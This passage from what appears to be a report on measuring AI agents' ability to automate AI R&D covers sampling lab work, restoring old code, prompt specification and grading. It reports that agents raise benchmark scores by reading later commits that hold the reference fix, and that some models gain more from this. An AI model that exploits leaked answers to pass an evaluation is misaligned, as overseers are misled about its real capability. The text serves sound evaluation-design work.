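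The 85% ceiling causes trouble even when the models rank in the right order. In two of Meta's groups, the order was right but the best model scored too high, so the system raised the pass mark from 60 to 75. Shahidi and colleagues also tried a set of tiny changes, each to one file and at most five lines. The models passed between 91% and 95% of them, and the system rejected the set, as the researchers had intended. Rejecting it was right for comparing models, because nearly all of them solved nearly all the items. But a team may make many tiny changes, and a test with this ceiling can never show that an agent does almost all of a team's work, which is the result that matters most for the labs' thresholds on automated AI R&D.

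The rule can also hide mistakes. In the first group, one model scored 0% because its identifier was invalid. The agent building the test mistook this for low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60, and the system accepted the set. The researchers later withdrew the set and told the agent to check that a model had run before reading its score.

Shahidi and colleagues discuss a related bias. Requiring models to rank in a certain order could remove items on which a weaker model has a real strength. They argue that such items can stay in the set because their checks apply only to total pass rates, and that models of similar strength share a tier. They also tested the finished sets on models and settings they had not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the items and GPT-5.4 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with long reasoning and 54.4% with brief reasoning. When the researchers shuffled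 the results so that no model was really better, a random set passed the checks within five tries at most 1.4% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the sets can distinguish better agents from worse ones, which is what Meta wanted. They don't show that GPT-5.5 can do 65.8% of Meta's work.

### When AI writes most of the code

Until recently, most of the changes a lab merged were its staff's own work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes an Anthropic statement that the share had passed 90% by November. The May figure counts lines of code, so one huge change by Claude can outweigh dozens of small ones by people, and the share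 of changes could be quite different. Anthropic considers the May figure conservative, partly because other programs generated some of the lines it did not credit to Claude.

Evaluators may want to keep only the changes that people wrote, for instance to learn how many hours a person needed. These changes become less representative of a lab's work as agents take over more of it. Suppose an agent can do 600 of a lab's 1,000 yearly changes. While people still write everything, a random sample of their changes gives the agent the right score of 60%. The next year, the lab hands those 600 changes to the agent, and people write only the 400 that it can't do. A test on human-written changes then gives the same agent a score near zero. A better agent that could also do 100 of those 400 would score 25%, though it could do 700 of the 1,000.

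Including changes that AI wrote creates the opposite bias. An agent finished each of these changes and reviewers accepted it, so each has already passed a test much like the evaluators' own. A newer model from the same lab will probably do well on them, and evaluators will learn little from the score about the tasks that agents tried and failed.

The pool also includes work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the lab had merged 10,000 changes that month, a random sample of 100 would have contained about eight of these similar fixes. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so random samples of merged code from the two years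 would reflect rather different jobs.

The work left to people is shifting from writing code to checking what AI has done. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more, people may spend more of their time verifying that it designed and ran experiments correctly. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Tests built from merged changes usually discard reviewers' comments and approvals. Evaluators could use these records, for example by giving an agent a proposed change and asking it to find the fault that a reviewer found.

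Evaluators can partly solve this problem by drawing items from requests, whoever carried them out, and recording whether a person or an agent did the work for each item. They can then report the two groups separately. Using work from before 2025 also avoids the problem, but those items become less like current work each year.

### Sampling from a list of the work

A better frame would start from the job rather than the code. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a first attempt at a list of the job's tasks. It is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks they involve. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too vague to use here, since one of its tasks is roughly to solve problems that involve hardware and software. Epoch AI wanted a more detailed list to avoid "streetlighting", its term for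 extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Its list has over 60 tasks in six categories. The table gives OpenAI's summary of each category, with suggestions for where a lab could look for items.

| Category | What it covers | Where a lab might find items |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Planning documents, meeting notes |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Proposals, design documents |
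| Build | Code and datasets | Tickets, merged changes |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Run logs, alerts, incident reports |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Notebooks, reports of results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Memos, review comments |

The tests described so far leave gaps in this list. A test built from merged changes draws nearly all its items from Build, and OpenAI's debugging tests draw mostly from Run and Analyse. Apart from Anthropic's next-step test, the tests include little from Decide.

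Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the task list covers choices such as which experiment to run next, but leaves out safety-critical ones such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Epoch AI also warns that future AI may do research in ways that look nothing like present human work, which the list would miss.

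A sampling frame needs both the kinds of work a lab does and the amount of each kind, which the lab would have to count. OpenAI has done part of this by sorting the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. But this count only covers the agents' output, and OpenAI's researchers may do a lot of planning without them.

Once evaluators have a count, they can divide the work into groups, called strata, and draw items at random from each. This is stratified random sampling. A plain random sample would be fair on average, but it could easily miss rare and important work. If 2% of a lab's recorded work consists of decisions, a random sample of 120 items would contain two or three of them on average. Drawing 20 items from each of Epoch AI's six categories gives a sample of the same size with 20 decisions. To estimate success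 on all the work, evaluators must then weight each category's score by its share of the work.

Reporting the strata separately is also useful, because agents' success rates differ so much between them. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's estimates for August to October 2026 were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. But estimates from small strata are imprecise. With 20 items, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, and reducing that to 10 points takes nearly 100 items per stratum.

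Even a good sample of single work items may not show whether AI is running whole projects. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may still take part in most of a lab's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. Anthropic has reported that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, but that share could come from scattered tasks or from a few projects that run almost without people. To find out which, evaluators could draw a few whole projects at random and test the agent on every step.

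Evaluators have to draw the items before anyone looks at how staff or agents did on them. If an item turns out to be unusable, they should keep it on the list and count it as unknown, because replacing it with an easier one would again bias the selection toward easier work.

Random sampling can also help with a funnel that already exists. In the invented example, the evaluators can treat the 880 discarded changes as another stratum and draw 60 at random. Experts then assess the agent's attempts by hand, with more time and more GPUs than the main test allows. Suppose they can't judge 10 of the 60, and the agent solves 20 of the other 50. Its success on the discarded changes is then between 20 and 30 out of 60, so its success on all 1,000 changes is between 38% and 52%. Sampling error widens that range to roughly 27% to 64%, which is still less than half as wide as the original range of 8%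 to 96%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but about 15 points of the range would remain until someone found a way to run the changes that nobody can judge.

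## How can past work be made to run again?

After drawing an item, evaluators have to rebuild the conditions in which the engineer worked. For the learning-rate ticket, they need a machine on which the old code still installs, a saved training run to resume, and a way to tell whether the new rate is right. They also have to keep the agent from seeing anything written after the fix.

### What a snapshot must hold

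The code is easy to restore. Version control software records every change to a codebase, so evaluators can go back to the *parent commit*, the state of the code just before the fix. But the code depends on many other things, and evaluators can copy only some of them.

| Part of the snapshot | In the learning-rate example | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parent commit | The code that resumes runs, before the fix | Copy it |
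| Dependencies (outside packages) | The training framework as it stood that week | Copy them, if the lab pinned (recorded) the exact versions |
| Compiled packages | Communication code built for one type of GPU | Copy the built files, since the old compiler may be gone |
| GPU driver | The software through which programs use the GPUs | Install the old version, if the test machine supports it |
| Internal libraries | The lab's own code for saving and loading runs | Copy them, unless they are too secret |
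| Datasets | The text the run was training on | Copy a sample, if nobody has deleted or changed the original |
| Job scheduler | The service that assigns GPUs to runs | Imitate it |
| Experiment tracker | The learning rates of earlier runs | Copy the records up to that date and imitate the service |
| Conversations | The thread that the ticket mentions | Copy what the chat system kept; spoken advice is lost |

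The driver is easy to overlook because it is normally installed on the machine, outside the container. Two machines with different drivers can therefore behave differently even when they run identical containers.

Simulated services cause subtler problems. A simulated scheduler might accept a request for 64 GPUs and report that the run has started, but it can handle only the requests its builder anticipated. If the agent sends an unusual but valid command, the simulation returns an error, and the agent may fail an item it would have solved at the lab.

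In large company codebases, having the right commit and packages may not be enough to rerun past work. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "time travel" problem, which the team met while building a test from Meta's code. Code search and similar services work only with the newest version of the code. Compilers and command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indices that build systems need expire within days or weeks. Companies also tend to delete test logs quickly, and their rules may forbid running outdated code near live services.

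Jha and colleagues take today's code and reverse only the change that the agent has to make. All the current tools then work, but the method fails if later edits conflict with the change. More old changes become unusable every month, so they rebuild their set of items regularly. These conflicts add another filter to the funnel, since the changes that stay usable longest are probably in code that nobody has touched since. Today's code may also contain hints. For example, if somebody has since written a second program that sets the learning rate correctly after a resume, the agent can copy it.

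### Setting up old code

When nobody saved the original environment, someone has to work out how to install the project and run its tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a study from the cloud company Nebius, compared two ways of automating this. One is a fixed pipeline, in which a language model reads a shortlist of files, writes the installation and test commands, and revises them using the error logs. The other is an interactive agent, which explores the code, tries to install it, reads the errors and keeps trying until the tests run.

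They tried both on 103 tasks, each from a different project, in ten programming languages. An attempt counted as a success only if the tests it found to fail before the fix and pass after it were exactly those found with a handwritten setup.

| Method | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| Agent with a smaller model | 17.4% | 46.1% |
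| Best agent | 27.1% | 62.7% |

Repeated attempts help the agents far more than the pipeline. If each attempt by the pipeline had an independent 12.1% chance of success on every project, ten attempts would succeed at least once on about 72% of projects. The actual figure was 15.7%, so the pipeline fails on nearly the same projects every time. By the same reasoning, the best agent would reach about 96%. It falls short of that, so it too almost always fails on some projects, though far fewer. The tests used open models from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

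Badertdinov and colleagues then used an agent to collect tasks at scale, allowing one attempt per project to save money. This worked for about 20% of the projects. Of roughly 584,000 candidate pull requests, about 41,000 ran and had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. These tasks come from projects that are easy to install, which software for training on many GPUs rarely is. Each task must also run in a single container, which rules out work that needs several services or an outside database.

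To save more effort, Badertdinov and colleagues worked out one setup per project, using its newest task, and reused it for all the older ones. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a test from ByteDance and Princeton built on six scientific codebases, took more work because it reconstructed the dependencies separately for each pull request, as of the date it was opened or close to it. This second approach is probably better for a frontier lab, where a setup from this month may not fit code from last spring.

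A lab has a big advantage over outsiders who collect public code, because its own systems ran the change successfully on the day it was merged. If the lab archives the container from its automated tests that day, nobody has to reconstruct it later.

### How the future leaks in

A copied repository usually includes its whole history, including commits made after the snapshot. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, the containers used for training had the fix among these later commits, and a single command that lists all commits was enough to find it. Disconnecting the network doesn't prevent this, because the history is already on the agent's machine.

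*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the containers for a public set of 300 tasks still held the reference fixes, because the cleaning code had covered only Python projects. When its researchers removed the later commits and retested eight models, none scored higher, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.

The leak can also distort comparisons between models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), cleaning the containers of another public test, SWE-Bench Pro, lowered Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, but GPT-5.4's by only 3.32 points. Models that look at the history more often gain more from it, even if they look only as part of ordinary exploration. Telling one small open model to inspect the history raised its score by 17% compared with its score on the cleaned version.

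Evaluators can remove the leak in two ways. The method in *Arctic-SWE* deletes every branch name and other label that points to a commit, disconnects the copy from its online source, and then has the version control program erase all commits that no longer connect to the snapshot. This keeps the earlier commits, and grading still works because the evaluators store the reference solution elsewhere. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a simpler method, which replaces the entire history with one commit. The first method is better for lab work, because an engineer who picks up the learning-rate ticket might well search old commits to see when the calculation last changed.

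An agent may also find the answer outside the history. If it has web access, it can look up the fix to a public bug. For internal work, it may find the answer through the company's own tools. Jha and colleagues say they could not block agents' access to change records without breaking normal functions. They excluded every request that named the solution by its identifier, but an agent might still find the change by searching for its subject. Packages can also reveal the answer. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) left a project's own package out of the downloads they supplied for testing, because a later version could contain the fix.

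In the invented example, the ticket now has the status "closed" and a link to the pull request. The documentation may have a new paragraph on resuming with a different GPU count, and the experiment tracker may list a run called "lr-fix-check". Evaluators can filter out records created after the snapshot date, but people also edit old records, so evaluators have to restore those to the text they had on that date. If the system kept only the latest text, evaluators have to choose between leaving the record out and risking a leak. Filtering and restoring records doesn't help if the model saw the fix in training.

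### Checking that an item works

Before any agent attempts an item, evaluators should run three checks in this order:

1. Run the hidden tests on the untouched code. At least one must fail, or an agent could pass by doing nothing.
2. Apply the reference solution and run the tests again. They must all pass, or nobody can solve the item.
3. Repeat both steps several times, always from the same starting state. The results must agree.

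A test can fail on the old code for the wrong reason, such as a machine that was slow to start. Jha and colleagues found that such tests later passed even when the agent had changed nothing, which inflated the scores. They now run each test three times on the old code, treat the first two runs as a warm-up, and accept the test only if it fails on the third. But a test that fails at random 20% of the time still has a 20% chance of being accepted, and an agent that does nothing will then pass it 80% of the time.

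Running the reference solution can reveal serious faults in the evaluators' own grading tools. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a custom program for grading a standard set of public tasks. When the researchers ran the known correct solutions through it, 23 of 50 failed every time. Without this check, even a perfect agent would have scored at most 54%. Ding and colleagues kept 113 of 120 tasks after requiring the reference solution to pass, and the untouched code to fail, three times out of three. Four of the other seven had run out of memory.

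An environment that runs the reference solution may not run other good solutions. Ding and colleagues also tested tasks offline, with only the packages that the reference solution needed. Six of 15 solutions that had passed the official grading failed because they used packages or versions that the reference did not, and all six passed once the researchers added those packages. The researchers had picked these tasks because they expected trouble, so this failure rate is not typical. They also tested 59 accepted solutions from their main sample in a stricter offline setting, and all still passed.

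Repeated runs are meant to catch unreliable tests, which programmers call flaky. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists common causes, including reliance on outside services, sensitivity to the time, random data, and parallel parts of a program that finish in varying order. It runs every test three times and discards those whose results differ.

Running the reference solution three times may not be enough to catch unreliable tests. Suppose each item has 20 hidden tests, and each test independently fails 1% of the time on correct code. A correct solution then passes all 20 with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so an agent that correctly solves 60% of the items will score about 49%. Yet about 55% of these items will pass all three runs of the reference solution. Evaluators would need 15 runs per item to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

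It takes less work to rerun the tests once whenever a solution fails. A correct solution then fails only if both runs go wrong, which happens about 3% of the time, and the agent's score recovers to 58%. But rerunning also makes an unreliable solution more likely to pass, and in code that coordinates many GPUs, that unreliability can be the bug the agent was supposed to fix.

Well-maintained environments can be quite stable, though. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the containers and reran 1,929 old evaluations of a coding agent on public projects, the majority verdict across three runs changed in only 16 cases.

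### Work that needs too many GPUs

The engineer in the example confirmed her fix on 64 GPUs. If that took half an hour, the check used 32 GPU-hours. Testing five models on 100 such items, with three attempts per item, would take 48,000 GPU-hours for the checks alone. Evaluators therefore need a substitute that uses less compute.

They can shrink the job, for example by saving a run on two GPUs and resuming it on four. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks training software at Amazon, gives good reason to think this would work for the learning-rate ticket. Of the 61 problems the system found in three training frameworks, five involved a resumed run that differed from the saved one without any error message. In one case the program lost count of its training steps, and the resumed run's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was off by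 up to 3.7%. Comparing the state before saving with the state after loading exposed all five, and that comparison may not need 64 GPUs.

Wen and colleagues also describe a job on eight machines with eight GPUs each that ran out of memory on long texts. They reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which showed that the cause was the length of the texts, not communication between machines.

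But some faults disappear when the job shrinks. Wen and colleagues first found 21 of their 61 problems in full training runs, including one in which every GPU looked busy while a single exchange of data never finished. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which covers 849 reported issues, found that 45.1% of the types of symptom were unique to frameworks for training on several GPUs or machines. A job shrunk to one GPU would probably miss most of these. Shrinking can also make an item easier. In the memory example, discovering that one machine was enough to cause the error was a large part of the diagnosis, so an agent given a one-machine version doesn't have to work that out.

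Evaluators can instead record a failure once and replay it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cloud-OpsBench* with 754 faults they caused in running cloud systems. They saved the logs, settings and measurements from each failure, and an agent that asks for a component's log receives the saved response. The agent has to decide what to ask for, which a fixed folder of logs wouldn't test. Replaying also gives every agent the same failure, whereas on a live system the same fault can be milder or worse each time, which makes agents hard to compare.

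Replay can't measure work that involves changing the system, and Wang and colleagues deliberately left repairs out. An agent with the learning-rate ticket could look up the rates in the failed runs, but it couldn't start a new run to test a theory or get an answer that nobody had saved. Replay does still show how an agent reached its conclusion. In 33.1% of cases on one of the two systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without having gathered all the evidence for it.

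The option that needs the fewest resources is to ask only for a diagnosis based on saved files, as OpenAI-Proof Q&A did. *No Second Run* (2026) suggests what the files should include. During a large training project, agents helped solve five problems that spanned several parts of the system, and they needed the infrastructure code, the training settings, the data pipeline and internal measurements from the run. The five diagnoses took about a month in total, while the report estimates that a single problem of this kind can take months without such support.

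However, a lab may not have the right files. Wen and colleagues used five tools to record what a failing job did, but four of them slow training, so they switched those on only when they reran the job. The files from an ordinary failed run would lack the evidence from those four tools, and an agent that can't rerun anything may be unable to find the cause. A diagnosis-only test also leaves out writing the fix and showing that it works. Wen and colleagues confirm each cause by rerunning the failed job with one change, which separates a correct explanation from a plausible one.

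Evaluators can estimate how often a scaled-down job passes faulty solutions by rerunning a random sample at full size. If 600 attempts pass the small version, they can rerun 30 of them on 64 GPUs, which takes 960 GPU-hours in total. If three of the 30 fail, roughly a tenth of the 600 passes are probably wrong, though with so few runs the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

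## How much should the prompt tell the agent?

Once the old code runs again, evaluators have to write the agent's instructions. The learning-rate ticket alone makes a poor prompt, because its original readers could also read the thread, knew the team's habits and could ask a colleague. People who work with agents supply this kind of knowledge as they go. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) recorded developers working with an agent on 33 tickets from open-source projects. The developers sent 269 prompts, about eight per ticket, and some contained knowledge about the implementation or the project's coding style that was not in the ticket. In a test, the agent usually gets one message and can't ask anyone questions.

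### Three versions of one ticket

In the thread behind the ticket, also invented, an engineer reports that the loss jumped when she resumed a run on 48 GPUs instead of 64. A colleague replies that each GPU still processes the same amount of data, so the total fell by a quarter and the learning rate should have fallen by a quarter too, from 0.0004 to 0.0003. Someone else adds that the program must not change learning rates that people have set by hand. The engineer then guesses that the fault is in the warm-up, the early part of a run when the learning rate climbs from near zero. But the actual cause is that the program calculates the rate from the old GPU count, which is stored in the saved run.

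| Version | What the agent receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ticket | The fifteen words | What the rate should be, the cause, the fix |
| Ticket with thread | The fifteen words and the messages | That the warm-up guess is wrong, the cause, the fix |
| Full specification | "On resuming, the program reads the GPU count from the saved run. Make it use the current count and scale the rate in proportion. Leave rates set by hand alone." | The code |

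The full specification is closest to the prompts in OpenAI's pull-request test. The specification's first sentence states the cause of the problem. If finding that cause took the engineer four of her six hours, the agent skips that work, but the evaluators may still record the item as six hours of work. Deleting the sentence doesn't help much, because "make it use the current count" implies the same cause.

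A safer version describes only the correct result: "When a run resumes on a different number of GPUs, its learning rate must change in the same proportion. A rate set by hand must not change." The agent then knows as much about the goal as the thread's readers did, but still has to find the fault.

### Too little information

The raw ticket leaves at least two choices open. Some engineers scale the learning rate in proportion to the amount of data per step, while others scale it by the square root, which would give about 0.00035 here. The ticket also doesn't specify how to handle rates set by hand. An agent that guesses between two options for each choice gets both right one time in four, however good its code is.

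But the agent may not have to guess. If the code that starts new runs scales the rate in proportion, a careful engineer would apply the same rule to resumed runs. A missing detail makes an item unfair only if the engineer knew it and the agent can't find it anywhere in the snapshot. Evaluators can use this test to decide what to add to the prompt.

Missing requirements are common even in well-known tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed and repaired a public set of 731 coding tasks. In 141 of them (19%), the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the original set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable and compares solving them to reading the maintainers' minds. The problem also occurs when a test's authors write and review the prompts themselves,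 as they did for the coding test DeepSWE. According to *TestJack* (2026), 29 of its 113 tasks have underspecified prompts.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the problems in two public benchmarks. Of the real requests, 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. To measure the effect of the missing information, the researchers cut 381 benchmark problems down to match the real requests. The share of tasks solved by seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a drop of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. The models' ranking also changed, with one moving from fourth place to second.

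Kim and colleagues also removed one type of information at a time, using four of the models. On bug fixes, removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the software environment and miscellaneous notes lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Rewriting the text in a casual style made no consistent difference. Earlier expert ratings fit this pattern. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, of 112 public issues experts had marked as badly underspecified, only 12% lacked reproduction steps and 3% lacked version details. Evaluators who have time to add only one thing to a bug ticket should therefore add a description of the correct behaviour.

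The loss on a lab's tickets could be much larger than 6.4 points. The shortened problems still averaged about 1,400 characters because they kept error messages and code, while the learning-rate ticket has only 84. But Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models, which may be better at filling gaps. The real requests in their study were also the opening messages of conversations, so the developers could add details later.

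### Too much information

A prompt that contains a diagnosis makes the agent look better than it is, because part of its score is owed to the person who wrote the diagnosis. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 65 public bug reports that contained every type of information under study, and on versions with one or more types removed. Removing the suggested fixes lowered the odds of success by 35%, and removing both the suggested fixes and the hints about where the bug was lowered them by 58%. For a bug that an agent would otherwise fix 70% of the time, a 58% fall in the odds lowers the chance to about 50%.

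Bruno and colleagues found no clear effect from removing the expected behaviour and the reproduction steps together, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. Suggested fixes may have masked an effect by already implying the desired behaviour, but removing the behaviour made little further difference even after the fixes and location hints were removed. Kim and colleagues tested nearly three times as many bugs, so their result probably deserves more weight on this point.

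Rewriters often put the solution into the prompt without meaning to. Dan and colleagues repaired one such task, from an email program, in which the original prompt told the agent to update the error handling around a specific call in a specific function. The repaired prompt states only which errors the program must raise when decryption fails. Other prompts had described the merged change file by file or copied expected values from the tests.

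Anyone who has seen the merged change can easily make this mistake. The rewriter has to make sure that a correct solution will pass the hidden tests, and the surest way is to describe the solution that already passes. She may also no longer notice which details belong to the problem and which to the answer. For example, "The program restores the old GPU count" reads like a description of the bug, but nobody knew it when the engineer filed the ticket. Language models have the same trouble when they rewrite prompts. Badertdinov and colleagues generated some of their problem statements from merged changes and had to add a step to detect and remove suspected leaks.

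Tests of automatic filters by Badertdinov and colleagues also suggest that knowing the answer makes a vague request look clear. They asked a language model to pick out underspecified issues and compared its answers with human ratings. Given only the issue, the model found 24% of the issues that people had marked as underspecified. When also given the merged change and the tests, it found only 10%. The drop could have other causes, since the model became more cautious in general and wrongly flagged fewer clear issues.

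Dan and colleagues told their engineers that the instruction must state any behaviour that the merged change added and the hidden tests check, but not how the change implements it. When a test checked only how the merged code was written, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

Function names are a harder case. Hidden tests often call new functions directly, so an agent that picks a different name fails even if its code is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a public task whose tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the prompt never mentioned. *AInsteinBench* avoids this by taking the signatures (names, inputs and outputs) of new functions from the merged change and adding those that the tests use to the prompt. The researchers rightly argue that agents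 would otherwise have to guess them, but a signature can also give away part of the solution. A function called `rescale_lr` with the old and new GPU counts as inputs would reveal most of the learning-rate fix. For this ticket, the evaluators could avoid the problem by having the tests resume a run and read its learning rate, without calling any new function.

Dan and colleagues checked each repair by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the merged change, write a solution from the new instruction alone. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The whole job took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged. Checking repairs this way catches missing requirements but not leaks, because a prompt that contains the answer makes the tests easier to pass. To catch leaks, evaluators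 could show the prompt to an engineer who can't see the code and ask her for the cause. If she can name it, the prompt contains the diagnosis. People need to settle these cases, since 26 of the 45 flags that Dan and colleagues rejected were mistaken claims of a leak.

### Filtering out vague tickets

A lab that doesn't want to rewrite its tickets could use language models to filter out the unclear ones. Badertdinov and colleagues used human ratings of 1,699 public issues. Three people rated each issue, and the researchers counted it as underspecified if at least one rater thought so. The published error rates imply that about 38% of the issues, or roughly 650, were counted as underspecified.

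The researchers chose a prompt that rarely flagged clear issues as underspecified. Human raters agreed with 83% of its flags, but it found only 10% of the 650 underspecified issues. Using it would remove about 65 of them, along with 13 clear issues, and 36% of the remaining issues would still be underspecified. The most sensitive prompt they tried found 40% of the underspecified issues. Using that one would leave 30% of the remaining issues underspecified, but a third of the issues it removed would be clear. The full system is probably stricter than either prompt, since it keeps an issue only when three different models approve it. That step removed about 22% of the tasks.

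This kind of filter is reasonable for collecting training data, which was the project's purpose. But a perfect filter would be worse than a weak one for measuring what an agent can do at a lab. It would remove every ticket like the learning-rate one, so the test would cover only the work of people who write long, careful requests.

### Keeping the vagueness

Critics can fairly object that rewriting incomplete instructions removes the test of whether agents can work out what they mean. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept after their repairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and the weakest of eleven systems solved 87.2%. These tasks come from public projects that the models may have seen in training, so a lab's own tickets would probably be harder. Still, when strong agents can do nearly everything a complete instruction asks for, it is more useful to test them on incomplete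 ones.

Testing the agent with only the raw ticket doesn't answer that question either. Engineers at the lab don't have to work from a fifteen-word ticket with no discussion thread and nobody to ask, and an agent given only that will fail some items that any engineer would also fail under the same conditions. A fairer test keeps the original ticket and gives the agent the other sources of information the engineer had.

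One of these is the archive of past discussions, which the agent can search. The archive should end when the engineer who fixed the bug picked up the ticket. If it ran until the merge, it could include a message she posted an hour before opening her pull request, such as "found it, we're restoring the old GPU count."

A simulated colleague can supply some of the information the archive lacks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 public issues until they lacked the detail needed to solve them. A second language model played the person who had reported the issue and answered questions using only the full issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change. Agents that asked it questions solved up to 74% more issues than agents that worked from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues.

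These gains came when the researchers required the agents to ask questions. Without being told to, the models almost never did. In a separate test of whether agents notice missing information, Sonnet 4 asked no questions on about 18% of the shortened issues even under the strongest encouragement, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more readily. The number of questions mattered less than their timing. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per issue and Sonnet 4 about four, yet they obtained nearly the same amount of information, because Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

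Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. It replied every time and gave the file locations to any agent that asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when it got the locations and 38% when it didn't, though the two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty. For the learning-rate ticket, the simulated colleague should know only what the ticket's author knew that day, including her wrong guess about the warm-up. Evaluators should also report how many questions the agent asked, because an agent that asks forty questions doesn't save anyone time.

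Real staff could answer the questions for a small sample of items. With 30 items, three attempts at each and four questions per attempt, they would answer 360 questions. At five minutes each, that would take 30 hours for every model tested.

Evaluators can also run all three versions and report a score for each. Suppose an agent solves 30% of items from the raw ticket, 55% with the thread and 80% with the full specification. The thread adds 25 points, and the other 25 come from work the rewriter did. If the next model scores 30%, 75% and 81%, it has become much better at using a messy discussion, but its score on the full specification barely shows the improvement. Running three versions takes three times as many runs, and the full specifications take hours of skilled work, but evaluators could write those for a random subset of the items.

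The three scores are useful for different decisions. OpenAI's High threshold describes an assistant to a researcher, who can explain what she wants, so the version that includes the thread and gives the agent someone to ask fits it best. Anthropic's condition that models could replace all its research engineers is harder to meet, because the agent would have to start from the fifteen-word prompt and find the rest itself by searching the archive and asking the right people.

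## How should a solution be graded against the merged change?

An agent that works on the learning-rate ticket eventually returns a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The evaluators have the engineers' merged change to compare it with, but the two will rarely match line by line. To see how different grading methods cope, suppose that the merged change adds a small function (a helper) called `rescale_lr`, uses it whenever a run resumes, and leaves rates set by hand alone. Its only test imports the helper and checks that a rate of 0.0004 on 64 GPUs becomes 0.0003 on 48. Three agents return these patches, all invented:

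| Patch | What it does | Is it good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Calls the existing code that sets the rate for new runs, and leaves rates set by hand alone | Yes |
| Overwrite | Adds a helper that also happens to be called `rescale_lr`, but changes rates set by hand too | No, it is wrong |
| Paste | Gives the right rate in every case, but copies the calculation into five separate scripts | It works, but a careful reviewer would send it back |

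### Similarity to the merged code

The easiest method measures how much of the merged change reappears in the patch, for example as the percentage of the merged change's lines that the patch also contains. If the merged change has 12 lines, the overwrite patch might contain ten of them and score 83%, because it lacks only the two lines that protect rates set by hand. The reuse patch is the only good one, but it might contain none of the lines and score zero, far below the incorrect overwrite patch.

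Similarity to the merged change is useful for detecting remembered answers. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, a Faros AI study, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) measured similarity for this purpose and graded solutions by other methods.

### Hidden tests

Most evaluations of coding agents run hidden tests, as OpenAI's pull-request test did. The best-known public example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. On each problem, an agent has to pass tests that fail on the old code and pass after the fix. It also has to pass tests that pass both before and after the fix, which show whether its patch has broken something else.

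Evaluators usually take these tests from the merged change. In the example, the merged test accepts only the incorrect patch. The reuse patch is correct, but it has no function called `rescale_lr`, so the test stops with an import error before it checks any learning rate. The paste patch fails for the same reason. The overwrite patch passes because the test never tries a rate set by hand.

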